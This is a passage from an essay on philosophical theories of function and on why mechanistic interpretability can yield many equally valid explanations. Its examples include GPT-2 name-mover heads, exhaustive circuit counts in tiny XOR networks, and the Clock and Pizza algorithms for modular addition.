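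Gualtiero Piccinini, who holds that a system's immediate surroundings determine what it computes, can reply that people usually use a computing system for the task that involves all its distinct inputs and outputs, which here is the three-valued function. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf answer that engineers do not always build systems that way, and Shagrir (2018), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, points out that giving the arm more than three possible movements recreates the ambiguity. When nearby facts are not enough, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf use facts about more distant surroundings. For example, activity in the amygdala, a brain region that processes emotion, may contribute to running on a treadmill or to escaping from a bear. The legs may move in much the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires facts about the surroundings.

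A component may also feed several others with different thresholds. It would then work as an AND gate for one and an OR gate for another, and neither would be its real function. This could be common in language models, because many later heads read from the same residual stream, but that is an extrapolation from the electronic case.

Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, separate the problem of how to group physical states from the problem of what the groups stand for. A slide rule adds lengths, but people multiply with it because its marks follow a logarithmic scale. Similarly, a gate with just two voltage ranges that computes AND when high stands for 1 and low for 0 computes OR when the labels are swapped. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, imagines a gate whose output is high if at least one input is high. Its inputs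 come from pressure sensors on the left and right of a robotic arm's gripping surface. If high voltage indicates pressure, a high output means pressure on at least one side, and OR explains what the arm does. If low voltage indicates pressure, a low output means pressure on both sides, and AND explains what the arm does.

Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent determines what the gate computes. He is arguing against Frances Egan, who regards this kind of content as a gloss that theorists add to a computation. Egan notes in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that Shagrir's conclusion would make the computation partly a gloss too.

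In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf do not think the ambiguity has to be removed, but they warn that a neuroscientist whose recordings fit AND should not yet conclude that the neurons compute AND, because the same recordings fit OR if the labels 0 and 1 are swapped. Some functions, such as NOT, stay the same under this swap. In other cases the neuroscientist needs more evidence, such as the properties of adjacent neurons. Settling for "AND or OR" would predict the recordings just as well but end the investigation too early.

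### Causal roles, selected effects and perspectives

"Function" can also mean what a part is for. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but biologists call only the pumping its function. They also say that a heart malfunctions when it stops pumping, which implies that it failed to meet a standard. Philosophers disagree about where this standard comes from. They developed their theories mostly for organisms, so applying them to neural networks is largely extrapolation.

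Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is the causal role that helps explain some capacity of a larger system. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. The heart's sound also has a function for someone explaining how doctors detect heart disease with a stethoscope. Circuit research fits this account easily, because ablation and patching measure what a component contributes to a chosen behaviour. The account also allows an induction head to have different functions in different behaviours. But any causal role can count as a function, so the account gives no independent reason to call an error a malfunction.

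Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead define a part's function by its history, as what earlier versions of the part did that helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce. Justin Garson extends the idea to other selective processes, including learning, the pruning of synapses and technological design. Training a neural network plausibly belongs on that list, because the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. An attention head's function would then be what it did that reduced the loss and so led training to strengthen or preserve its weights.

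GPT-2 small was trained to predict the next token of text from the web. Sentences like "John gave a drink to Mary" must have been a tiny fraction of that text. So if training favoured copying in the name mover heads, it was probably because copying helps with many kinds of text. This counts against describing the heads' function in terms of indirect objects.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training, favored spare capacity. This is also a claim about selection. If they are right, the backup heads' function is to stand in for missing heads. Comparing networks trained with and without dropout might test this.

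On a historical account, two systems with the same structure can have different functions if their histories differ. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* raises this awkward consequence on behalf of philosophers who explain systems by their organisation. Suppose an engineer typed in weights identical to those of a trained network. The copy would behave in exactly the same way, but any functions its heads had would come from the engineer's design and not from training. Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs can ignore the difference.

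Carl Craver's position is closer to Cummins's. He holds that functions depend on the investigator's perspective, and that the world contains causal relations but no true functions. Investigators assign a function to decide which of those relations to include in an explanation, and much can depend on their choice. Galen, for example, thought the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, so he took the wall between its two sides for a filter. William Harvey compared the heart to a pump, which led him to identify the roles of its muscles correctly.

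### Whether levels depend on perspective too

Craver also believes that levels of organisation are real features of the world. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that he can't hold both views:

1. To assign a function to a component is to choose some causes as its inputs and some effects as its outputs.
2. Craver and William Bechtel hold that causation happens only within a level, so a component must be on the same level as whatever it interacts with.
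3. Once these interactions are in place, they constrain which things count as wholes above the component and which as parts below it.
4. An investigator who assigns a different function can therefore end up with different levels, and the two hierarchies may not fit together.

The paper's example is ephaptic coupling, in which a group of neurons generates an electromagnetic field that alters the firing of a single neuron. To explain how a signal crosses a synapse, neuroscientists treat the sending and receiving neurons as interacting parts on the same level. To explain ephaptic coupling, they treat the field and the neuron it affects as the interacting parts, and place the neurons that generate the field one level down. If the receiving neuron at a synapse also helps generate a field that affects the sending neuron, the two neurons are on the same level in the synaptic explanation but on different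 levels in the ephaptic one.

Chiang and colleagues observed slow waves of activity spreading through hippocampal tissue that they had cut to rule out synaptic transmission, and they built a computer model in which the electric field accounts for the spread. Neuroscientists don't doubt that ephaptic coupling occurs, but they still disagree about whether it plays much of a role in normal brain function. A supporter of selected effects might use this disagreement to defend a single hierarchy, arguing that evolution selected synaptic transmission and that ephaptic coupling is a by-product. Craver can't make this argument because he doesn't regard any function as more genuine than another.

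The argument is a serious problem for anyone who accepts that causation never crosses levels. The example is less secure, because it assumes that the neurons make up the field as parts make up a whole. If the neurons only cause the field, they interact with it on one level, and the hierarchies no longer conflict.

Transformers may contain a similar case. Before a head in GPT-2 reads the residual stream, the network rescales the whole vector according to its overall size, which depends on everything that earlier components have written. A researcher who traces a name from one head to another would put both heads on one level. A researcher who studies the rescaling would treat the whole stream as acting on the later head, and the earlier head's output as one part of that stream. Neither is mistaken, and they should still agree on how ablating the earlier head would affect the logits, because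 the results of interventions do not depend on which perspective a researcher chooses.

### Boundary conditions

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave a more general account of what the description of a part leaves out. In "Life's Irreducible Structure" (1968), he observed that every piece of a watch obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, but that those laws do not determine that the pieces form a watch, because they leave open the metal's shape and arrangement. He called what the laws leave open "boundary conditions" and held that a machine's design uses the laws by fixing those conditions. He argued similarly that a DNA sequence can carry information only because chemistry does not determine the order of its bases. He concluded that neither machines nor living things reduce to physics and chemistry.

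In Shagrir's circuit, physical law and the circuit's construction determine the output voltage for any pair of inputs. The threshold of the downstream switch is a boundary condition on the circuit, because nothing about the circuit determines it.

One objection is that boundary conditions are themselves physical facts, so a complete physical description would already include them. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (Ellis, 2020) reproduces an exchange of messages in which the physicist Carlo Rovelli made this objection. Rovelli imagined identical-looking games of chess on two planets, where the rules differ only in whether a player may castle after moving the king. Players who know different rules have different memories, and therefore different synapses. In Rovelli's view, the context (here, the rules) cannot differ unless the underlying physical state also differs.

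Ellis grants this for short periods, while the structures that channel the physics stay the same. He replies that these structures change over longer periods. Learning alters the connections between neurons, and new information keeps arriving from outside, so a brain's initial state does not determine its later states. Rovelli had already said that the relevant state is the state of a larger collection of particles, because what happens to a person depends on many outside influences.

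Rovelli seems to be right about determination, because a description that includes the surroundings also includes the incoming information. But he thereby concedes the point that matters for function, which is that the state of one brain, or of one attention head, may not be enough to fix what it is doing, even if the state of some larger system is. Boundary conditions can therefore be entirely physical, as long as they lie outside the part. In a neural network, they will be facts about other weights, the data and the software that runs the model. This argument doesn't need Polanyi's stronger claim that machines are irreducible.

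### Which parts have functions at all

A theory of function applies only after someone has divided a system into parts. Franklin-Hall, in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that philosophers of mechanism have not explained what makes one division better than another. Her example is a neuron's capacity to release neurotransmitters after neurotransmitters reach it. In the textbook explanation, channels open in the cell membrane, sodium rushes in, and a wave of further openings travels along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release. She then constructs three poor explanations that also describe organised parts changing in regular ways:

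- Side effects. The membrane might vibrate slightly whenever neurotransmitters bind to it. An explanation could cite the vibration in place of the real causes and still predict the release.
- Quarter-neurons. An explanation could cut the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- Atoms. An explanation could track every atom in the cell.

Philosophers of mechanism have a standard meant to exclude each of these. Explanations should cite causes, divide the system at its natural joints and describe it at the right level. Franklin-Hall finds all three underdeveloped, and the quarter-neurons are the clearest illustration of why. Scientists can detect quarter-neurons with several kinds of instrument, manipulate them and find them in healthy cells. Quarter-neurons even pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability, because changing one changes the neuron's output and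 stimulating the neuron changes the quarter-neuron.

Franklin-Hall tries a stricter requirement on Craver's behalf, that the relevant properties of a part must be stable in every condition in which the neuron's behaviour is stable. Quarter-neurons meet this requirement too, since their only relevant property is the capacity to pass the signal along. A critic could dismiss that property as artificial, but would then need a theory of which properties are natural. One could also accept whatever parts scientists already use, but this only reports their practice and doesn't justify it. The same problem affects levels, because "one level down" means "in terms of the immediate components", and applying that definition requires already being able to tell a component from a chunk.

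A similar trick works on GPT-2 small, whose 12 layers can be divided into four blocks of three. Each block modifies the residual stream and passes it on, its activity varies with the prompt, and ablating it would probably damage performance on the indirect object task. This description is true and causal, but it explains almost nothing. Boundary conditions do not exclude it, because they help fix the function of a part that someone has already chosen. Wang and colleagues' heads seem to support more specific predictions than the blocks do, such as what happens when a researcher inverts the position signal and leaves the name signal alone. That is a good reason to prefer heads to blocks, but some other unit might do better still.

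### What surrounds a component in a language model

Several facts outside a component can help settle what it does. The examples in the right-hand column come from Wang and colleagues. Classifying them as boundary conditions is an extrapolation from Polanyi.

| Boundary condition | What it can settle | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | Which of the component's possible effects occur in practice | On repeated random tokens, most name movers also push the next-token prediction up or down |
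| Upstream components | What information reaches the component | Patching the S-inhibition heads shifts the name movers' attention towards the repeated name |
| Downstream components | Which differences in its output matter | The S-inhibition heads influence the answer by changing where the name movers attend |
| Read-out | Which differences in the final scores count as behaviour | The correct name beats the other name in 99.3% of cases but receives only 49% of the probability |
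| Training objective | Which effects training favoured | Negative name movers may reduce the loss from confident errors (a conjecture) |

Neuroscientists already use a cell's surroundings to work out its function. Yin and Cardona (2026), in *Neural circuit function inference with LLMs*, used a language model to propose a function for each of roughly 9,000 cell types in the fruit fly brain. Their automated search of the literature found experimental evidence for only 411 of them. For each type, they gave the model its direct connections, its indirect links to sensory neurons, and the known functions of other cells linked to it. They withheld anything already known about the type itself, partly because experiments in one context may reveal only some of what a cell does.

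Yin and Cardona then checked 488 cell types with known functions. The model's proposals resembled published descriptions of the same type more closely than descriptions of other types. When they removed the known functions of the other cells from the prompt and disguised those cells' names, the resemblance fell in 77% of cases, so the proposals did not come simply from training text about each cell.

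They could compare one proposal with an experiment published after the model's release. The proposal was that a cell type called LoVPN amplifies visual features only when competing senses are quiet. The experimenters found that LoVPN responded more strongly to light after they removed the flies' antennae, which serve other senses. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and a resemblance between two pieces of text is a weak measure of whether a function is correct. The method also lists several possible functions for a circuit, grouped by behavioural context. Wiring and neighbours evidently narrow the options but do not always leave just one.

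### Boundary conditions and scope conditions

A boundary condition helps determine what a part does, while a scope condition limits what a researcher claims about it. The switch's 4.5-volt threshold is a boundary condition that makes Shagrir's circuit work as an AND gate. "For inputs between 1 and 6 volts" is a scope condition on the claim that it does so, since the circuit might behave quite differently at 20 volts. Replacing the switch would change the circuit's function, whereas testing the circuit at 20 volts would only show whether the claim extends that far.

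Conditions that define a part's function are easiest to confuse with conditions that limit a claim about it when they concern a model's inputs. If functions are selected effects, a model's training text helps determine what its heads are for. Wang and colleagues wrote their 15 templates after GPT-2 was trained, so the templates did not help determine the functions of its heads. They limit the claim instead, because a circuit that holds for one template may not hold for another. On Cummins's account, the behaviour that a researcher chooses to explain is part of what defines a function, so a choice of templates can both define the function and limit the claim.

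Disagreements about scope, such as whether a name mover copies only names, call for a wider range of tests. Disagreements that arise from different boundary conditions also require researchers to record which later components respond to the part in each test. For example, one researcher may say that an induction head predicts repetition, and another that it signals where a name appeared. Both can be right if the head's output raises a logit directly in some contexts and reaches the S-inhibition heads in others.

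## Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Philip Kitcher wanted to see the rival explanation before worrying about it. That demand is hard to meet for a language model, which has too many parts for anyone to check every possible explanation. A computer can do most of the checking for a network of seven neurons. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of roughly this size on simple logical functions, enumerated candidate explanations, and kept those that met the criteria interpretability researchers normally use.

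### Two ways to search

They tested two strategies, which they call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

Where-then-what starts by finding a circuit, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-2. For the tiny network, the researchers ran each candidate circuit with everything else deleted, and called it perfect if it always gave the right answer on the test data. They then tried to label each neuron in a perfect circuit with a logic gate. A label was valid if some cut-off on the neuron's activation reproduced the gate's output, given the labels already assigned to the neurons feeding into it.

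What-then-where starts with an algorithm. The researchers took a logical formula, matched its intermediate steps to neurons, and tested the match with interchange interventions, which replace a neuron's state with the state it has on another input. A match was perfect if the formula correctly predicted the network's output after every swap (an interchange intervention accuracy of 1).

### Two algorithms for exclusive or

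The main example is exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). Another is to check whether either input is 1 while the other is 0: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a).

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | Either but not both | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | One without the other |
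|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fifth and eighth columns are identical, so researchers cannot tell from the network's answers which formula it uses. They look inside the network because the intermediate columns differ.

Looking inside the network doesn't immediately settle the matter, because a neuron can be as ambiguous as Shagrir's circuit. If a neuron computes $a + b$, a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. A neuron that computes $2a - b$ can take four different values, so there are three places to put the cut-off between them. At 1.5 it computes "a AND NOT b", at 0.5 it copies $a$, and at −0.5 it computes "NOT (b AND NOT a)".

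### The counts

The example network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It has 18 connections, so there are at most $2^{18}$, or 262,144, ways to choose which to keep. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid gate interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. A diagram in the paper lists "25 unique abstractions" for this stage, with no explanation of the difference. When they started from algorithms, they tried only the two formulas above. Both fitted perfectly, with 159 minimal mappings in total. A mapping is an assignment of the formula's steps to the neurons that carry them.

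Other networks with the same layer widths, trained on various gates without noise, averaged 52 circuits and 107,000 interpretations, but only 2.7 algorithms and 10 mappings. So a huge number of interpretations is typical of these networks, although 159 mappings is far more than usual.

As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing valid. The circuit figures are also lower bounds, because the researchers skipped any circuit that kept more than about 70% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The number of possible sets of connections grew about a billionfold over the same range, from $2^{10}$ to $2^{40}$, so the share of candidates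 that met the criteria fell even though the number that met them rose.

Spare capacity seems to be part of the reason. When Méloux and colleagues kept the width at three and trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, with no clear change beyond that. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small networks on logical tasks, also found that wider layers produce more equivalent circuits and that simpler tasks make circuits more redundant. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

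Better training did little to narrow down the explanations either. Training for longer slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Adding noise to the inputs roughly halved the number of circuits but raised the total number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate. This suggests that the number of explanations depends at least as much on how permissive the criteria are as on training.

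They also trained a somewhat larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search all of it, so they searched only its last layers, a block with three inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, using the activations that real images produce there. The block contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be combined with all the earlier layers to make a circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least that many. This evidence is useful because the inputs are no longer limited to four cases. But the block was tiny and the task easy, and they counted the circuits without interpreting them.

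These counts all concern rival explanations of a single network, but we can also ask whether networks that behave identically work the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested every set of hidden units in 30 small, perfectly accurate recurrent networks trained on running parity (exclusive or applied repeatedly along a sequence). The smallest set that carried the answer, by the study's chosen threshold, had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These differences are a case of multiple realisation, and they don't show whether each network has only one explanation.

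### How many of the explanations conflict

Méloux and colleagues say that most of the explanations in their example are incompatible. They call two explanations incompatible even when both place the same algorithm in different locations, which is a looser standard than requiring them to predict different effects of the same intervention. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 45,543 interpretations, or of the 159 mappings, differ in their predictions.

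There are reasons to expect a much smaller number. Exclusive or has only four distinct inputs, so without noise a neuron has at most four activation values. Any cut-off between two of them produces a gate, so in the first hidden layer only a neuron that barely responds to its inputs would fail to get a label. Labels in later layers must also fit the earlier ones, but four inputs leave few chances for a mismatch.

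The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit, taken from a second network trained on exclusive or, in enough detail to work out what each one predicts. The circuit has two neurons in its first hidden layer, which we can call R and S. R computes NOT (a AND b) with a cut-off of −0.003 and NOT (a OR b) with a cut-off of 0.321. S can also be either gate. In twelve of the interpretations, R computes NOT (a AND b) and S computes NOT (a OR b), and in the other twelve the gates are swapped.

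One extra run would eliminate half of them. It would give the circuit the input (0, 0), for which the right output is 0, and copy into R the state R has on (0, 1). If R computes NOT (a AND b), its value is 1 on both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. If R computes NOT (a OR b), its value changes from 1 to 0, so the output should become 1.

The twelve that remain use only three different sets of cut-offs, with four interpretations for each set. The four agree about the value of every neuron on every input and differ only over what a gate would do with combinations that never occur in normal use. Suppose R computes NOT (a AND b) and S computes NOT (a OR b). The list describes one neuron in the next layer both as "R OR S" and as a copy of R, with the same cut-off of 0.777. The two descriptions disagree only if R is 0 while S is 1, which no input can produce because R is 0 only when both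 inputs are on and S is 1 only when both are off. An experimenter can create that combination by copying R's state from the input (1, 1) and S's state from (0, 0), and then check whether the next neuron is above its cut-off. Tests like this would leave at most one interpretation for each set of cut-offs, so at most three of the original 24.

Some of those three might not conflict. Two of the listed interpretations agree on every step that leads to the output and differ only in how they label a neuron that neither uses. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar point about circuits in general, that adding a variable that contributes nothing to the output gives a formally new model that is just as faithful.

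This reduction may not hold for the full total. The researchers chose this circuit to illustrate their results because it had only 24 interpretations, while the 59 perfect circuits in the same network had 114,230 between them. The example does show that many competing interpretations survive because the where-then-what criteria are applied only to normal runs. They are real alternatives, but in this case a few easy experiments would rule out most of them.

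### One algorithm in two places

In the same network, Méloux and colleagues also tested all 56 formulas for exclusive or up to a fixed depth. Only four passed, with 12 mappings in total. The four did not include "one without the other", so here interchange interventions distinguished the two algorithms. Two of the four are the other two with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps, so counting each such pair once leaves two formulas and six mappings.

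The simpler of these is "either but not both". One neuron carries NOT (a AND b), and two others, P and Q, each perfectly match (a OR b). Méloux and colleagues would treat "P carries it" and "Q carries it" as conflicting explanations. Suppose we run the network on (0, 0) and copy into P the state it has on (0, 1). The output should change to 1 if P carries (a OR b), and stay at 0 if only Q does. Both mappings have perfect scores, so the output must change to 1 when we change either neuron alone this way. Each mapping is right about its own neuron and wrong if it implies that the other doesn't matter. The mappings are better thought of as incomplete than as rivals, and an account that mentions both P and Q would replace them.

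The longer formula computes exclusive or and then checks, redundantly, that at least one input is on. In one of its mappings, Q represents this check. Copying Q's state from (0, 1) into a run on (0, 0) should leave the output at 0, because the rest of the formula still gives 0. The simpler formula predicts 1 for the same run. The two cannot both have perfect scores under the paper's definition, yet both are on the list. Perhaps the software treated the two occurrences of (a OR b) in the longer formula as one variable. Either way, the number of mappings deserves some caution.

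More demanding tests reduce the number of rival circuits as well as the number of interpretations. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about another toy network, compares subcircuits by exchanging activations between runs on different inputs. Several subcircuits scored perfectly when their own activations were exchanged. Exchanging the activations of everything outside them left a single winner, because the rest of the network could interfere with the other subcircuits. But the winner was a set of neurons, and versions of it with different connections still tied on every score. The author suspects that tests based on activations may not be able to narrow the choice further and plans to examine the weights.

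### Whether one explanation is needed

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this non-uniqueness is a problem. If an explanation only has to predict or control a network, several can serve equally well. On their conference poster, they add that non-uniqueness is a problem if interpretability is supposed to provide understanding. In that case, they see room for stricter criteria.

The obvious way to choose among the explanations is to prefer the sparsest circuit. They doubt that this is enough, since sparsity never singled out one explanation in their experiments, and one extra node seems a poor reason to dismiss a different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which preferring the sparsest circuit leads to the wrong explanation. A system copies its input $X$ to two nodes, $A$ and $B$, and outputs $A$ OR $B$. With the other node set to 0, either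 node alone reproduces the system's behaviour, so there are two equally small circuits. If $A$ is forced to 0 while $X$ is 1, the system still outputs 1 because $B$ is on, but the circuit that contains only $A$ outputs 0. The circuit that contains only $B$ fails in the same way when $B$ is forced to 0. Only the larger circuit, with both nodes, gives the right answer in both cases. If nobody has run these interventions, the paper recommends reporting that either pathway suffices rather than picking one.

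Méloux and colleagues are more hopeful about causal abstraction, a formal theory of how a network's states map to the variables of an algorithm. It would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. P and Q show why this could help, because a mapping that left out either neuron would fail. Méloux and colleagues also recommend checking explanations against several criteria at once, as Vilas and colleagues propose.

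They still accept that uniqueness may be unattainable, and they compare the situation to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrangian or Hamiltonian terms. The two formulations use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. This precedent may be less worrying than they suggest, because for most ordinary systems a standard transformation turns the states of one formulation into the states of the other. The formulations therefore do not conflict if the test is whether their predictions match under a map. "R computes NOT (a AND b)" and "R computes NOT (a OR b)" are harder to reconcile because, as parts of the full interpretations, they predict different outputs for the same run.

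## Networks that do arithmetic, read as different algorithms

A network with hundreds of neurons has too many candidate explanations to list, so researchers usually work out one algorithm by hand and check it against the weights. Several teams have done this for the same kind of arithmetic network and reported different algorithms.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock face the modulus is 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network began to handle new pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

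Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places numbers on a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, and does the same for $b$. The attention and MLP layers then combine these values according to two identities:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

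A third identity gives a score for each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder.

On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, 9 is at 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 is at 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which correspond to 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

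With 113 numbers on the circle and $k = 1$, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which makes them hard to tell apart. The network mainly uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2, because a step of one turns the five circles by very different angles.

Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the network's loss, while removing everything except those five reduced it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also found that, for 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the loss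 by only 3%.

The account also explained the delay in learning. At each stage of training, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The circular method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock and argue that it depends on the attention mechanism to multiply the two inputs. They trained networks on addition modulo 59, and in one they fixed the attention weights at a constant, so that attention could only add the two embeddings before passing the sum to the MLP. That network still learned the task, using a method they call the Pizza.

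The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a+\mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint for 1 + 1 is on the edge of the circle at 30°. The midpoint for 9 + 5 is in the opposite direction, at 210°, halfway from the centre to the edge. Both lie on one line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add to 2 on the clock. The network can therefore find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, like identifying a pair of opposite slices in a pizza.

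To treat opposite directions alike, the network needs absolute values. These are easy to build from ReLU, the operation in each MLP neuron that replaces negative numbers with zero. The approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ then doubles the angle from $w(a+b)/2$ to $w(a+b)$. The final scores resemble the Clock's, with an extra factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

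The extra factor makes some sums harder. The right answer scores 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.5 for 9 + 5. For 10 + 4 it scores 0, because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock and their midpoint is the centre. The sum 9 + 3 has the same midpoint but a different answer. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but some pairs come close. The constant-attention network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three. More circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not nearly opposite on another.

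Zhong and colleagues devised two measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

| Measurement | Clock | Pizza | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | Lower | Near 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes to each number's embedding. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, the two responses must match. In the Clock they usually differ, because the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. It is low for the Pizza because the difference determines the extra factor.

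They also fitted both formulas to the constant-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, but the Clock formula still explained 75%. A high figure is expected because the formulas share a cosine, and over evenly spread inputs their squared correlation is $8/\pi^2$, or about 0.81. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have accepted the 75% fit and attributed the rest to noise. Nanda and colleagues' 95% fit is much better evidence, although they had no Pizza formula to compare it with.

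When Zhong and colleagues raised the attention setting from constant to ordinary, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher setting. Some networks may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Neither algorithm describes all the networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of these networks for future work. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The strictness of the test may partly explain the difference.

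### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. Take 60 + 41 modulo 91, where 91 is 7 × 13:

1. Modulo 7, the numbers leave remainders 4 and 6, which add to 3.
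2. Modulo 13, they leave remainders 8 and 2, which add to 10.
3. The only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 modulo 7 and remainder 10 modulo 13 is 10, so the answer is 10.

Numbers that share a remainder form a coset, so the theorem finds the answer where two cosets overlap. It does not help directly with 59 or 113, because primes have no smaller factors to use. McCracken and colleagues therefore define an approximate coset as a set of numbers at which a wave takes similar values. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6 and 12. With modulus 67, a wave of the same frequency has the values 1, 0.996 and 0.98 at those numbers. A neuron that follows this wave still responds most strongly to numbers separated by small multiples of six. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and adding the logits picks out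 the number that fits them all.

A network needs only a few frequencies to separate the right answer from the rest. McCracken and colleagues derive a formula for how many are enough when they are chosen at random. At modulus 59, five frequencies give a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores less than nine-tenths of the right one, and at modulus 1,000 it takes seven. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embeddings instead use every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

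McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron that follows a wave will activate on an approximate coset, so finding approximate cosets adds little to finding waves. Their more informative claims are that neurons follow simple waves, that a few frequencies suffice, and that networks favour exact cosets when the modulus allows them. They tested the first claim by replacing neurons with fitted waves, and the networks kept their perfect accuracy across many training settings.

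Under this template, Clock and Pizza still disagree, but at a finer level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can be very different. The template specifies which approximate cosets contain the answer, but not whether the network multiplies embeddings or averages them. For 10 + 4 on a single 12-hour circle, the Clock gives the right answer a full score, the Pizza gives it zero, and the template is compatible with either.

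In an appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the shared solution at Marr's computational level. It seems to belong at the algorithmic level, as a coarser description than Clock or Pizza, because a lookup table that stored every answer would compute the same function as these networks without following the template.

### Whether the Clock exists

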